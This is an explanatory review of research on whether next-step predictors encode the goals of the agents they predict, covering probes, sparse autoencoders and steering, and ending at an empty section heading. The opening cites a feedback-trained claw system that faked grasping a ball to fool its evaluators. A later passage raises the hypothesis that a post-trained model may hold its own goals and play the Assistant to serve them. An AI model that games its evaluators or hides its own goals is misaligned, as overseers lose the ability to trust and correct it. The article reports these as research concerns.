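# Do models trained only to predict behaviour represent the goals of the agents they predict?

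## What the question asks and which models can answer it

A predictor is a model trained only to assign probabilities to an agent's next action or the next piece of a text. The people and programs it learns to predict usually have goals, but the training data contain only their behaviour. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have asked whether such a model learns to represent those goals or relies only on surface patterns in the behaviour.

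In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) built about the simplest version of the problem. They placed four walls and eight coloured cells at random on a seven-by-seven grid. A simulated walker moves one square at a time and has to step on certain colours in a certain order, avoiding the others. The team recorded many walks and trained a neural network to predict each next move from the layout of the grid and the walk so far. The network never received the list of colours or any score. If the red cell lies to the left and the blue cell to the right, the way the walker turns depends on its destination, which the layout alone does not determine. The destination is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that shapes the data but never appears in it. Kobayashi and colleagues found it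 inside the trained network, at least in part, both by reading the network's internal state and by altering it.

The same question matters in practice when the agents are people. Engineers who train AI systems by reward need a numerical score for good behaviour, and such scores easily go wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system trained on human feedback to grab a ball with a claw, which learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball. Models trained on human writing have processed an enormous record of people pursuing goals. If such a model represents what people want as a distinct variable, engineers might be able to read out that variable instead of specifying what people want from scratch. This may not be possible if the information is spread over thousands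 of unrelated rules for predicting behaviour.

### Training on the next step

At each step of a walk, the network in the grid experiment outputs a probability for each of the four moves. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, to make the move the walker made more probable. The penalty at step $t$ is $-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t})$, where $a_t$ is the actual move and $o_{1:t}$ is everything observed up to then. A network that gives all four moves equal probability has a penalty of 1.39 per step, and one that gives the actual move 90% has a penalty of 0.11. Kobayashi and colleagues could also add a penalty for mispredicting what the network would observe next, which would still train only prediction and use no destination label.

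A language model does the same with text, with authors in place of walkers. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines it as a distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ over the next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the tokens before it. Andreas concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because some text has no particular intention behind it and some comes from automated processes.

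The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Most of the models in question are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a vector at each position in the sequence, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the grid network, this vector has 256 entries and passes through six layers. The weights are the same for every walk once training ends, so the residual stream is the natural place to look for a representation of where the walker is heading on a particular walk.

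### Goals, beliefs and plans

Most of the literature uses the vocabulary of the belief-desire-intention model, which describes an agent by what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses the example of a computer system that manages air traffic. The system's beliefs are its information about the world, including the wind, which it can measure only in some places and may be wrong about. Its desires are its objectives, which are to land one flight at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and keep the runway as busy as possible, and these may conflict. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. It needs intentions as well as desires because its time is limited. Deciding again at every moment would take too long, but always carrying out an old decision to the end would mean ignoring changes in the wind.

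The idea that intention is something more than desire comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987). An intention commits a person to act, which even a very strong desire need not do, and people tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman holds that the plans in intentions are typically partial. For example, someone can decide on a trip in March and choose the flight later.

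Rao and Georgeff distinguish goals from desires because AI researchers usually require an agent's goals to be compatible with one another. A looser definition works better for asking what a predictor represents, under which a goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that together with an agent's beliefs explains its choices. The definition includes beliefs because somebody who walks towards the red cell may want red, or may want blue and be mistaken about where blue is. This ambiguity cannot arise in the Google experiment, because the researchers computed the walkers' routes from the true layout, so only the goal is hidden. Goals are harder to infer in stories and conversations, because the people in them are often wrong about things.

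The grid also shows how loosely researchers use these words. A walker's overall task is a sequence of six colours, which one might call its desire. At any moment it is heading for one pair of colours in that sequence, which is closer to an intention, and its route around the walls is a plan. Kobayashi and colleagues look inside the network for the current pair, which they call a "subgoal" or an "abstract action" interchangeably.

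Andreas distinguishes beliefs from desires statistically, which suits neural networks because they have no component designed to hold desires. A belief is a part of the agent's state that shares a lot of information with the agent's past observations. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but shares a lot of information with the agent's actions.

### Predicting, encoding and using

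Someone who says that a predictor "understands" an agent's goal could be making any of these claims:

- The model predicts goal-directed behaviour well.
- The model encodes the goal, meaning that some feature of its activations varies with what the agent is after.
- The model uses that feature when it computes its prediction.

Accurate prediction does not show that a model encodes the agent's goal. On an open stretch of grid, the rule "repeat the last move" is right most of the time, yet it makes no reference to a destination. A large network could combine many such rules, with exceptions for walls and corners, and predict fairly well.

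To count as encoding the goal, a feature must also mark red whether red is on the left or the right. In a layout where red is on the left, "heading left" and "heading for red" describe the same walks, so a feature that tracks direction would look like one that tracks the goal.

A network can also carry information that it never uses. A researcher might be able to recover the destination from the activations even though the later layers compute the next move from something else. Researchers therefore do two kinds of experiment. In one they read a label off the activations, and in the other they change the activations to see whether the prediction changes to match. Andreas makes the same distinction for text. *Language Models as Agent Models* claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text.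 It separately claims that these representations causally influence the words that come next.

A model must encode a goal to use it, but using the goal doesn't guarantee good predictions. A model could correctly encode that a chess player wants to trade queens and still be poor at working out how a strong player would do it.

### Whose goal

The question is about the goals of the predicted agent, meaning the person, program or character whose behaviour the model predicts. Whether the model has goals of its own is a separate question, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve "goals represented in a neural network".

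Ngo and colleagues say that a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that proposes many sequences of actions, uses one learned model to predict where each would lead and another to estimate the reward, and refines its proposals accordingly. A second network trained to predict PlaNet's actions might well encode the outcomes that PlaNet favours, but that alone would not mean it favours them itself.

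Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both, even though the two sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author. A language model trained on the encyclopedia has to infer from the start of an article which type of author is writing, and can then continue it in line with that author's beliefs. The model as a whole has no consistent view of the encyclopedia's subject matter, but it encodes a lot about what the authors believe.

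The same distinction can be made for real language models. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give a language model the start of a story. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has secretly been pursuing himself. The model continues the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. The researchers argue that to write this, it has to model what Linda and David each want and believe. They think it is sensible to speak of David's goals but much more doubtful to speak of the language model's.

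Others study the doubtful part directly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 differently worded questions about each of many cases, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others. For the most capable models, this number ranked pairs of answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. This is evidence that one can usefully attribute beliefs to the model that answers (or to one running copy of it, or to the character it plays; Smolin and Wilder leave this partly open). It doesn't show what the model encodes about anyone else's beliefs.

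### Goals that vary and goals that everyone shares

A predictor needs a variable for the destination only because destinations differ from walk to walk. If every walker had been heading for red, the network could have learned one procedure, "find red and step towards it", and stored it in the weights. Its activations would not have needed to distinguish walkers heading for red from other walkers.

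Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built this division into a network at DeepMind. The network observes several past episodes of an unfamiliar agent, compresses them into a short vector, and predicts what the agent will do next. The vector holds what distinguishes this agent from others, while the network's weights hold what the agents have in common. In the simplest experiment, they trained separate copies of the network on different populations of random walkers. In one population nearly every walker had a favourite direction, and in another the walkers mixed directions more evenly. Each copy learned to draw nearly optimal conclusions from a few observed steps, given the population it had trained on. It had therefore learned how consistent walkers tended to be before it observed any particular walker.

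The walkers in the Google grid also share goals. They all take a shortest path and avoid colours that are out of turn. No walker in the standard data prefers a longer route, so researchers have no contrasting cases with which to train a classifier to detect a preference for short ones. The same could be true of aims that almost all humans have, such as avoiding pain, and these are presumably among the most important for recovering human values. Text helps somewhat, because for nearly every common motive, fiction and history contain characters who lack it, and a language model has to predict them too.

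### Which models count as evidence

The cleanest evidence comes from models trained only to predict. The grid network had been trained only this way when Kobayashi and colleagues examined it. They used rewards later, but only to train a separate controller attached to the frozen network. The networks of Rabinowitz and colleagues mostly qualify, but one experiment also trained on labels for what the agents believed, so it can't show that prediction alone would have taught the network what they believed.

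For language, the model trained only to predict is the base model, which has been trained to predict the next token on a large body of text and has had no further training. Hardly anyone outside research talks to one. Developers post-train it with instructions, human preferences or rewards until it answers as a helpful assistant. A post-trained model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but they partly reflect what raters preferred or reward functions scored highly, as well as how text tends to continue.

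Papers do not always keep the two apart. The story about Linda and David comes from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sample texts that open *Language Models as Agent Models* come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that Andreas credits to work on training models to follow instructions. Two of them continue a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. Pat predicts that both will fall at the same rate if the prompt makes Pat a physicist, but expects the ball to land first if the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration. These continuations are a good example of a model fitting a character's beliefs to what that character is likely to know, but we can't tell from them whether next-token training was enough to produce the ability.

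A representation found in a post-trained model may come from either pretraining or post-training. Anthropic compared the internal representations of many characters in three language models and found that the largest difference among the representations was how much the character resembled an AI assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. Researchers would have to examine the base models to find out whether post-training created that arrangement. Marks and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into separate features) fitted to a base model typically still works on the post-trained version. So a result on a post-trained model makes it more likely that the base model has the same representation, though it is hard to say how much more likely.

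Post-training also makes it harder to tell the predictor's goals from those of the agent it predicts. Marks and colleagues propose that a post-trained model is still mainly predicting a character, the Assistant, whose personality the extra training has refined. If that account is complete, a goal found in such a model belongs to a character, as David's does. But the model might instead have acquired goals of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. The researchers say they are unsure how complete their account is.

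Agents trained by reward from the start are even less like models trained only to predict behaviour. Ngo and colleagues cite the finding that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, learned human chess concepts, including some that conventional chess engines use to score positions, such as king safety. AlphaZero's training rewarded it for winning. Representing king safety helps it choose its own moves, and it could have learned to do so without having to work out what another player wanted.

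## Why predicting an agent may require inferring its goal

There is a short argument from elementary probability theory that the best possible predictor must infer something about an agent's goal if that goal is hidden and affects what the agent does. This would be true even though the predictor's training penalty has no term for goals. The implications for real networks are less clear, because real networks are never the best possible predictors.

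### The mixture formula

Suppose every agent has one goal $g$, and goals occur with frequencies $p(g)$. In situation $s$, an agent with goal $g$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_g(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_g$ is the agent's policy. The predictor receives the history $h$ of the agent's past actions and every situation up to the current one, but not $g$.

The average logarithmic penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, given everything the predictor has observed. The best prediction is therefore $p(a \mid h)$. Since the agent has one of several possible goals, this is an average of what agents with each goal would do, weighted by how probable each goal is given the history:

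$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_g p(g \mid h)\, \pi_g(a \mid s)$$

The weights $p(g \mid h)$ follow from Bayes' rule. Each goal starts with weight $p(g)$, and every observed action multiplies that weight by the probability that an agent with that goal would have taken that action. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

The history affects the formula's prediction only through the current situation and these weights. If two histories end in the same situation but suggest different goals, and those goals favour different actions, the best predictions also differ. Information in the history about the goal must therefore affect the prediction in some way.

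Ortega, Wang and colleagues derived the same formula from the training procedure in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). They draw a generator at random, use it to produce a sequence, and train a network to predict the sequence without giving the network the generator's identity. The network reaches its lowest possible loss when its predictions match the weighted average of the generators' predictions. A trained network that reaches this loss adapts to each new sequence through its activations, while its weights stay fixed.

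A model could satisfy the formula exactly without representing goals, by using an enormous table that lists the right probabilities for every possible history. But there is a reason to expect something more like a goal variable, which is that it is more compact. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, whereas a few weights over goals, together with one policy per goal, cover all of them.

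### A walker with two possible goals

For example, a walker might move along a line with a red cell at the left end and a blue cell at the right end. The goal is the red cell for half of all walkers and the blue cell for the other half. At each step, a walker moves towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

The walker goes right, right, left. A walker that wants blue does this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and a walker that wants red does it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The two goals were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that this walker wants blue is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. The probability that its next step is to the right is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

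| Steps so far | Probability that the goal is blue | Probability that the next step is right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| right | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| right, right | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| right, right, left | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A predictor that ignores the history assigns each direction a probability of 0.5 and has an average penalty of 0.69 per step. If it had the goal as an input, its penalty would be 0.50. Inferring the goal can therefore reduce the penalty by up to 0.19 per step, and training favours the inference only because of this reduction. Networks can learn such inferences, and Rabinowitz and colleagues trained networks that did so for random walkers.

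### What the predictor has to retain

In the table, one step right leads to the same numbers as right, right, left, because each step right multiplies the odds on blue by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each step left divides them by 4. If the walker has taken $d$ more steps right than left, the odds on blue are $4^d$ to 1, regardless of the order or total number of steps.

This makes the net displacement $d$ a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. Formally, $\phi(h)$ is sufficient if $p(\text{future} \mid h) = p(\text{future} \mid \phi(h))$. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it has the same value for any two histories that give the same distribution over futures.

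Ortega and colleagues looked for such a summary in a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) trained on tosses of coins with unknown biases. In theory, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so heads then tails should lead to the same memory state as tails then heads. A plot of the network's memory states closely resembled the theoretical diagram. They warn that training does not guarantee that a network will find the minimal summary, and that runs from different random starting points can produce different summaries.

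To predict well, a model trained only on the next step may have to keep evidence that doesn't affect the step immediately ahead. Suppose both colours lie beyond the same long corridor, one to the left of its far end and one to the right. Every walker goes down the corridor, so the goal makes no difference until the walker reaches the end and turns. A predictor that had discarded the earlier evidence would predict that turn badly. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, state the general point that a predictor working from a running memory will predict worse later if it merges two histories that imply the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the more distant future.

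*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers. One of its data sources emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. An ideal observer can be in any of 36 states of belief about where the source is in its cycle and which bits came before, and many of these states imply the same probabilities for the next bit.

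Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the 36 belief states, then compared the distances between the network's representations of these states with the distances between the true beliefs. The two matched closely ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Differences in next-bit predictions explained the distances between representations much less well (0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that did not affect its immediate output. These distinctions were spread over several layers and mostly missing from the last one, which only has to produce the next bit.

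The result may not hold for larger models. The sources had only three to five hidden states, and the team did not test whether the network computes its beliefs by anything like Bayesian updating. The theorem about memory also applies most directly to recurrent networks. A transformer can look back at the whole sequence at every step, so it might re-evaluate the evidence each time instead of storing the result.

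### Goal or displacement

In this small world, the best estimate of the walker's goal can be calculated from its net displacement, and vice versa. So even if a probe trained to read the goal from a network's activations does as well as the evidence allows, its accuracy can't show whether it is reading a goal estimate or displacement. The network may only have counted steps or, if every walk starts from the same square, registered the walker's position.

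Even with the colours shuffled between walks, the network could ignore them, because a walker that has mostly gone right will probably keep going right whichever colour is there.

Swapping the colours in the middle of a walk can distinguish a network that tracks the goal from one that tracks displacement. Suppose that after the walker steps right, right, left, the researcher swaps red and blue while the walker watches, and the walker's preference stays the same. A network that tracks the goal still gives a probability of 0.8 that the goal is blue, but blue is now on the left, so it predicts a step to the right with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A network that tracks displacement still predicts a step to the right with probability 0.68.

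If the training walks contained no swaps, both networks had the same loss, so training would not favour either. If they contained swaps, the displacement-tracker's average penalty on the step after this one is 0.90, against 0.63 for the goal-tracker. Training would then favour a count of the steps the walker took towards blue, wherever blue was at the time. This count gives the odds on each goal and combines correctly with a new layout. Someone could object that it is only a count, but it's hard to say what else a goal estimate would have to do in a world this simple.

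### The same theory for text

For text, the hidden variable can be anything that shapes a document, such as its topic, its format or what its author wants. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) call it a concept in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their formula for the best continuation is the mixture formula with concepts in place of goals. In their example, GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the most likely next word after the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The shared concept is the Wikipedia-style biography, in which a person's nationality typically follows their name. Andreas's account, in which a language model infers what kind of author is writing, is a version of the same idea.

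Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction converges on the right concept if there are enough examples and the concepts differ enough from one another. They also assume that the model has fitted its training data exactly. There is some evidence that real language models depart from ideal Bayesian prediction. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work that found they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must satisfy when the order of the observations carries no information.

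After the walker takes one step right, the probability of another is 0.68. The prediction rises to 0.76 if the walker goes right again and falls to 0.50 if it goes left. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average to 0.68, as the property requires. A Bayesian predictor's predictions don't drift in a particular direction on average, by its own probabilities. A language model that violates this rule does not follow the formula exactly, but it could still carry a rough estimate of the hidden variable and update it imperfectly. The grid network is an encouraging case, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that the evidence for the correct subgoal in its activations grew as a walk went on, as the theory predicts.

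### When the goal need not be represented

Inferring the goal can reduce a predictor's average log loss by at most the mutual information between the goal and the next action, given the situation. For the walker, this is the 0.19 per step calculated above. The argument loses its force when the possible reduction is zero, when a simpler method achieves most of it, or when training fails to achieve it.

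The saving is zero if all agents share a goal, because one weight in the formula is then always 1.

Inferring an agent's goal doesn't improve prediction when the context already determines the behaviour. A walker in a narrow corridor may have only one way to go. Someone singing an anthem will sing the same next word whether out of patriotism or politeness, so a language model that has memorised the anthem can predict it without inferring the singer's motive. If a prompt states the goal, the model has to use it but doesn't have to infer it.

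Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. When the colours are at opposite ends of the line, a walker that wants to reach blue moves exactly like one that wants to get away from red. A predictor can treat the two goals as one without losing accuracy, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to recover a reward function from it. Training on some walks with a different layout would push the predictor to distinguish the goals, but only weakly if such layouts are rare.

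Habits are a more common problem in practice. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this problem in networks that are trained to predict an expert's actions and then used to act. Because consecutive actions are so similar, a rule that uses only the expert's past actions can reach a low error without any information about the surroundings, even on recordings outside the training set. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. The expert brakes on seeing the pedestrian, but the network has learned to repeat its last action, so it brakes late or not at all, even though its loss was low in both training and validation. If an expert changed what they were doing only once in a hundred frames, repeating the last action would be right 99% of the time and wrong only at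 the changes, when the expert's aims matter most.

Sometimes, though, habit is the correct explanation for an agent's behaviour. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, which the experimenter later paired with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats carried on. Predicting what an extensively trained rat will do requires knowing its training history more than its current desires.

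Gershman and colleagues showed people a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home either two or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. A commuter who planned each trip would take it, but one acting from habit would keep to the old route. Among participants who had watched two trips, 94% expected the commuter to take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had watched eight. These expectations were probably too high, since in an earlier study of virtual mazes most people overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. An observer who always explains behaviour by goals can therefore predict worse than one who allows for habit.

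Finally, data and computation are limited. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) names two conditions for a trained network to match the ideal Bayesian predictor: some setting of its weights must be able to represent the solution, and training must find that setting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) points to experiments in which transformers and recurrent networks reached the optimum, so the conditions can sometimes be met. But rare goals are hard to learn. If a goal matters as much as the walker's does, but only on one step in ten thousand, representing it lowers the average penalty by about 0.00002, and many other improvements will lower it more.

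### Predicting and imitating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that predicting human text can require more ability than writing it. For example, a text might give the hash of a password (a scrambled code that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse) and then the password itself. Anyone can write such a text by choosing the password first, but a model would have to reverse the hash to predict the password.

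Less contrived text has the same asymmetry. Someone asked to make up a nonsense word can say anything, but a predictor scores well only if it gave that particular word a high probability, so modelling what the speaker was thinking would help it. Similarly, the walker needs only its own goal and one policy, whereas its predictor needs the policies for both goals and a running estimate of which goal the walker has.

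Shai and colleagues give a more formal version using computational mechanics. In this theory, the smallest mechanism that can generate a sequence is typically much smaller than the smallest one that can predict it. Their simplest source has three hidden states, but the beliefs that an ideal observer can hold about it form an infinitely detailed fractal.

Critics of Yudkowsky's argument accept that the ideal predictor would be extraordinarily capable, but doubt that we can infer much from this about what a network with limited resources will learn. One critic imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a player trained on this game will most likely win only a third of the time. Another critic suggests that the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is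 often to run something like the process that produced them. A model that did this would be imitating the person, and might represent a goal much as the person pursuing it does.

Experiments on planetary orbits support the critics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, but its answers were poor. When they fitted formulas to its answers for five samples of solar systems, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity each time.

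*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure largely to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences. When their transformer could draw on a long history, it learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler did. It represented forces, as Newton did, only when they restricted its attention to the last few positions. An ellipse is enough to predict where a planet on a fixed orbit goes next. Like displacement for the walker, it predicts well without representing the cause and can fail when conditions change.

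Vafa and colleagues also trained models on the board game Othello. When they trained one further to output the current board, it often produced an incorrect board that still had the correct set of legal moves. Across five network designs, the models tended to treat different positions alike if they had the same legal moves. By Riechers and colleagues' argument, an ideal predictor would distinguish such positions, because they usually lead to different legal moves later. A model's response to further training is only indirect evidence of what its activations contain, and they may have encoded the distinctions in a form that the new task did not use. But these models had trained on 20 million games, and the positions they tended to confuse were those with the same legal next moves.

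## How researchers test for a represented goal

Researchers look for goals with the same tools they use for any other property of a network. Tests that only read the activations give weaker evidence than tests that change them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. If $x$ is the residual stream at one layer and one step of a walk, the probe's output is

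$$p(\text{goal} \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

$W$ has one row of weights for each possible goal. In the grid network, $x$ has 256 entries, so each row has 256 weights. Multiplying $W$ by $x$ and adding the constants $b$ gives each goal a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers choose $W$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples and leave the network unchanged.

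The label for each step is the goal the walker had at the time. Researchers know it because they programmed the walkers, but the network must never have received it. Otherwise a successful probe might show only that the network had learned what it was taught. Researchers also have to score the probe on examples they did not use to fit it, because 256 weights per goal are enough to memorise a small set. Holding out whole walks is safest, since neighbouring steps of the same walk produce similar activations.

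A high score on held-out walks shows that the activations contain information about the goal that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the network uses this information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. A good probe for refusal supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods used, and roughly half of the claims could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

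A low probe score is not conclusive either, because the probe may miss information that the model represents. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe on the language model DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions only 32% of the time, slightly better than chance. An attention probe, a more flexible classifier that can combine many positions in the text, predicted it 88% of the time.

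The drawback of a flexible probe is that it might compute the goal itself. If the activations preserve the layout and the agent's path so far, a powerful enough probe could infer the destination from them even if the network never did.

### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

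A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe did almost as well on random labels. In the grid, a comparable control might assign a random colour to each layout and train the probe to output that colour.

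Some papers use a simpler control, in which the random labels are unrelated to the input. *Reasoning Theater* reports that its attention probe scored 28% after training on random labels, and takes this as a sign that the original probe was reading out information rather than doing extra computation. But no probe, however powerful, can predict the right answers after training on pure noise. This control can therefore catch leaks between the training and test data, but it can't replace a control task that the probe could memorise.

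*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one only memorises, which makes the task not much like the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so it is probably best used to compare probes on the same activations.

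Another control is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Random weights scramble the input but often preserve much of it, and may happen to combine it in useful ways. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested linear probes for over a hundred distinctions in a language model before and during training. Before training, median accuracy was already 65% on the residual stream and 80% on the hidden units, where chance is 50%. At the first checkpoint after training began, it was 99.8%. So a probe that scores 80% may have found nothing that the network learned. The gap was even smaller in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, where probes for parts of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual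 words.

As a baseline, researchers can also give the classifier only what an observer could see, such as the layout and past moves, and nothing from the network. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends using the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. For the walker on a line, the evidence for blue is a sum over steps, so a linear classifier given the steps would match any probe. If the colours change ends between walks, the evidence depends on the combination of steps and layout, and the same classifier could do no better than guess. A probe that succeeds there is reading something the network has computed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports both patterns in language models playing games. The baseline did nearly as well as the probe at identifying an opponent's fixed strategy, but stayed near chance for the opponent's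 type.

None of these controls rules out a feature that the network computes but that merely accompanies the goal. Testing on held-out walks doesn't help if the feature accompanies the goal in those walks too. Researchers can instead fit the probe on some layouts and test it on others where the two no longer coincide, for example with red on the left in the first set and on the right in the second. This separates the goal from the walker's displacement. For text, they can test the probe on stories with different wording, settings and characters. They also need to separate the agent's traits from its goals in this way. A network that predicts chess moves might encode a player's skill, and if strong players tend to want different things from weak ones, a probe for goals could score well by detecting skill instead.

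### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a goal that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They rewrite the activations $x$ as a combination of many learned directions, of which only a few are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

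where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $z$ lists how strongly each direction is active. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate a direction and give it a name, such as "wants revenge".

The name given to a sparse autoencoder feature is only a hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed the activations fairly well. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored close to fully trained ones on standard measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing. A sparse autoencoder is a good way to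 find candidate goal features, but these candidates need the same tests as a direction found by a probe.

### Steering

Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether a network uses it. In steering, they add a direction $v$ to the activations, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and let the later layers run as usual. They often calculate $v$ as the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. If adding a "red" direction makes the network predict steps towards red in every layout, the later layers respond to that direction.

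Steering experiments also need a control, because pushing a network in almost any direction can sometimes have the intended effect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used directions from probes to redirect an agent trained by reward. At the third layer, directions from trained probes worked 98.8% of the time and those from random probes 27.8%. The random result had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points between runs, so a single random comparison could have been misleading.

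Even well-controlled steering doesn't identify the direction the network normally uses. Some directions don't affect later layers, so adding one of them to $v$ gives a different vector with the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small changes, where the network is approximately linear. They also calculated steering vectors for traits such as politeness in two ways. For sentiment in one model, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), but the difference between their effects was below the researchers' threshold for negligible. This comparison is weaker evidence if neither vector did much, since two weak interventions would also look alike, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

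The problem is worse when researchers train the intervention to produce the behaviour. Kobayashi and colleagues steered their grid network with a separate matrix $U^{(g)}$ for each subgoal, using the update $x \leftarrow x + U^{(g)}x$. They froze the network and trained each matrix to make the network predict the moves of walkers with that subgoal. When they switched the matrices on in the right order, the network completed colour sequences that were longer than those in training and followed new orders.

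This is good evidence that the frozen network has most of what it needs to walk to a chosen colour, because a simple matrix is unlikely to compute routes around walls by itself. But the training used the true subgoals as labels and searched for any change that produced the right walks, so it may have found a signal that never occurs when the network predicts an ordinary walker. Also, a probe could read the subgoal from the middle of the network through to the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle. It worked less well near the end, perhaps because the network had already turned the subgoal into a move.

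### Activation patching and interchange interventions

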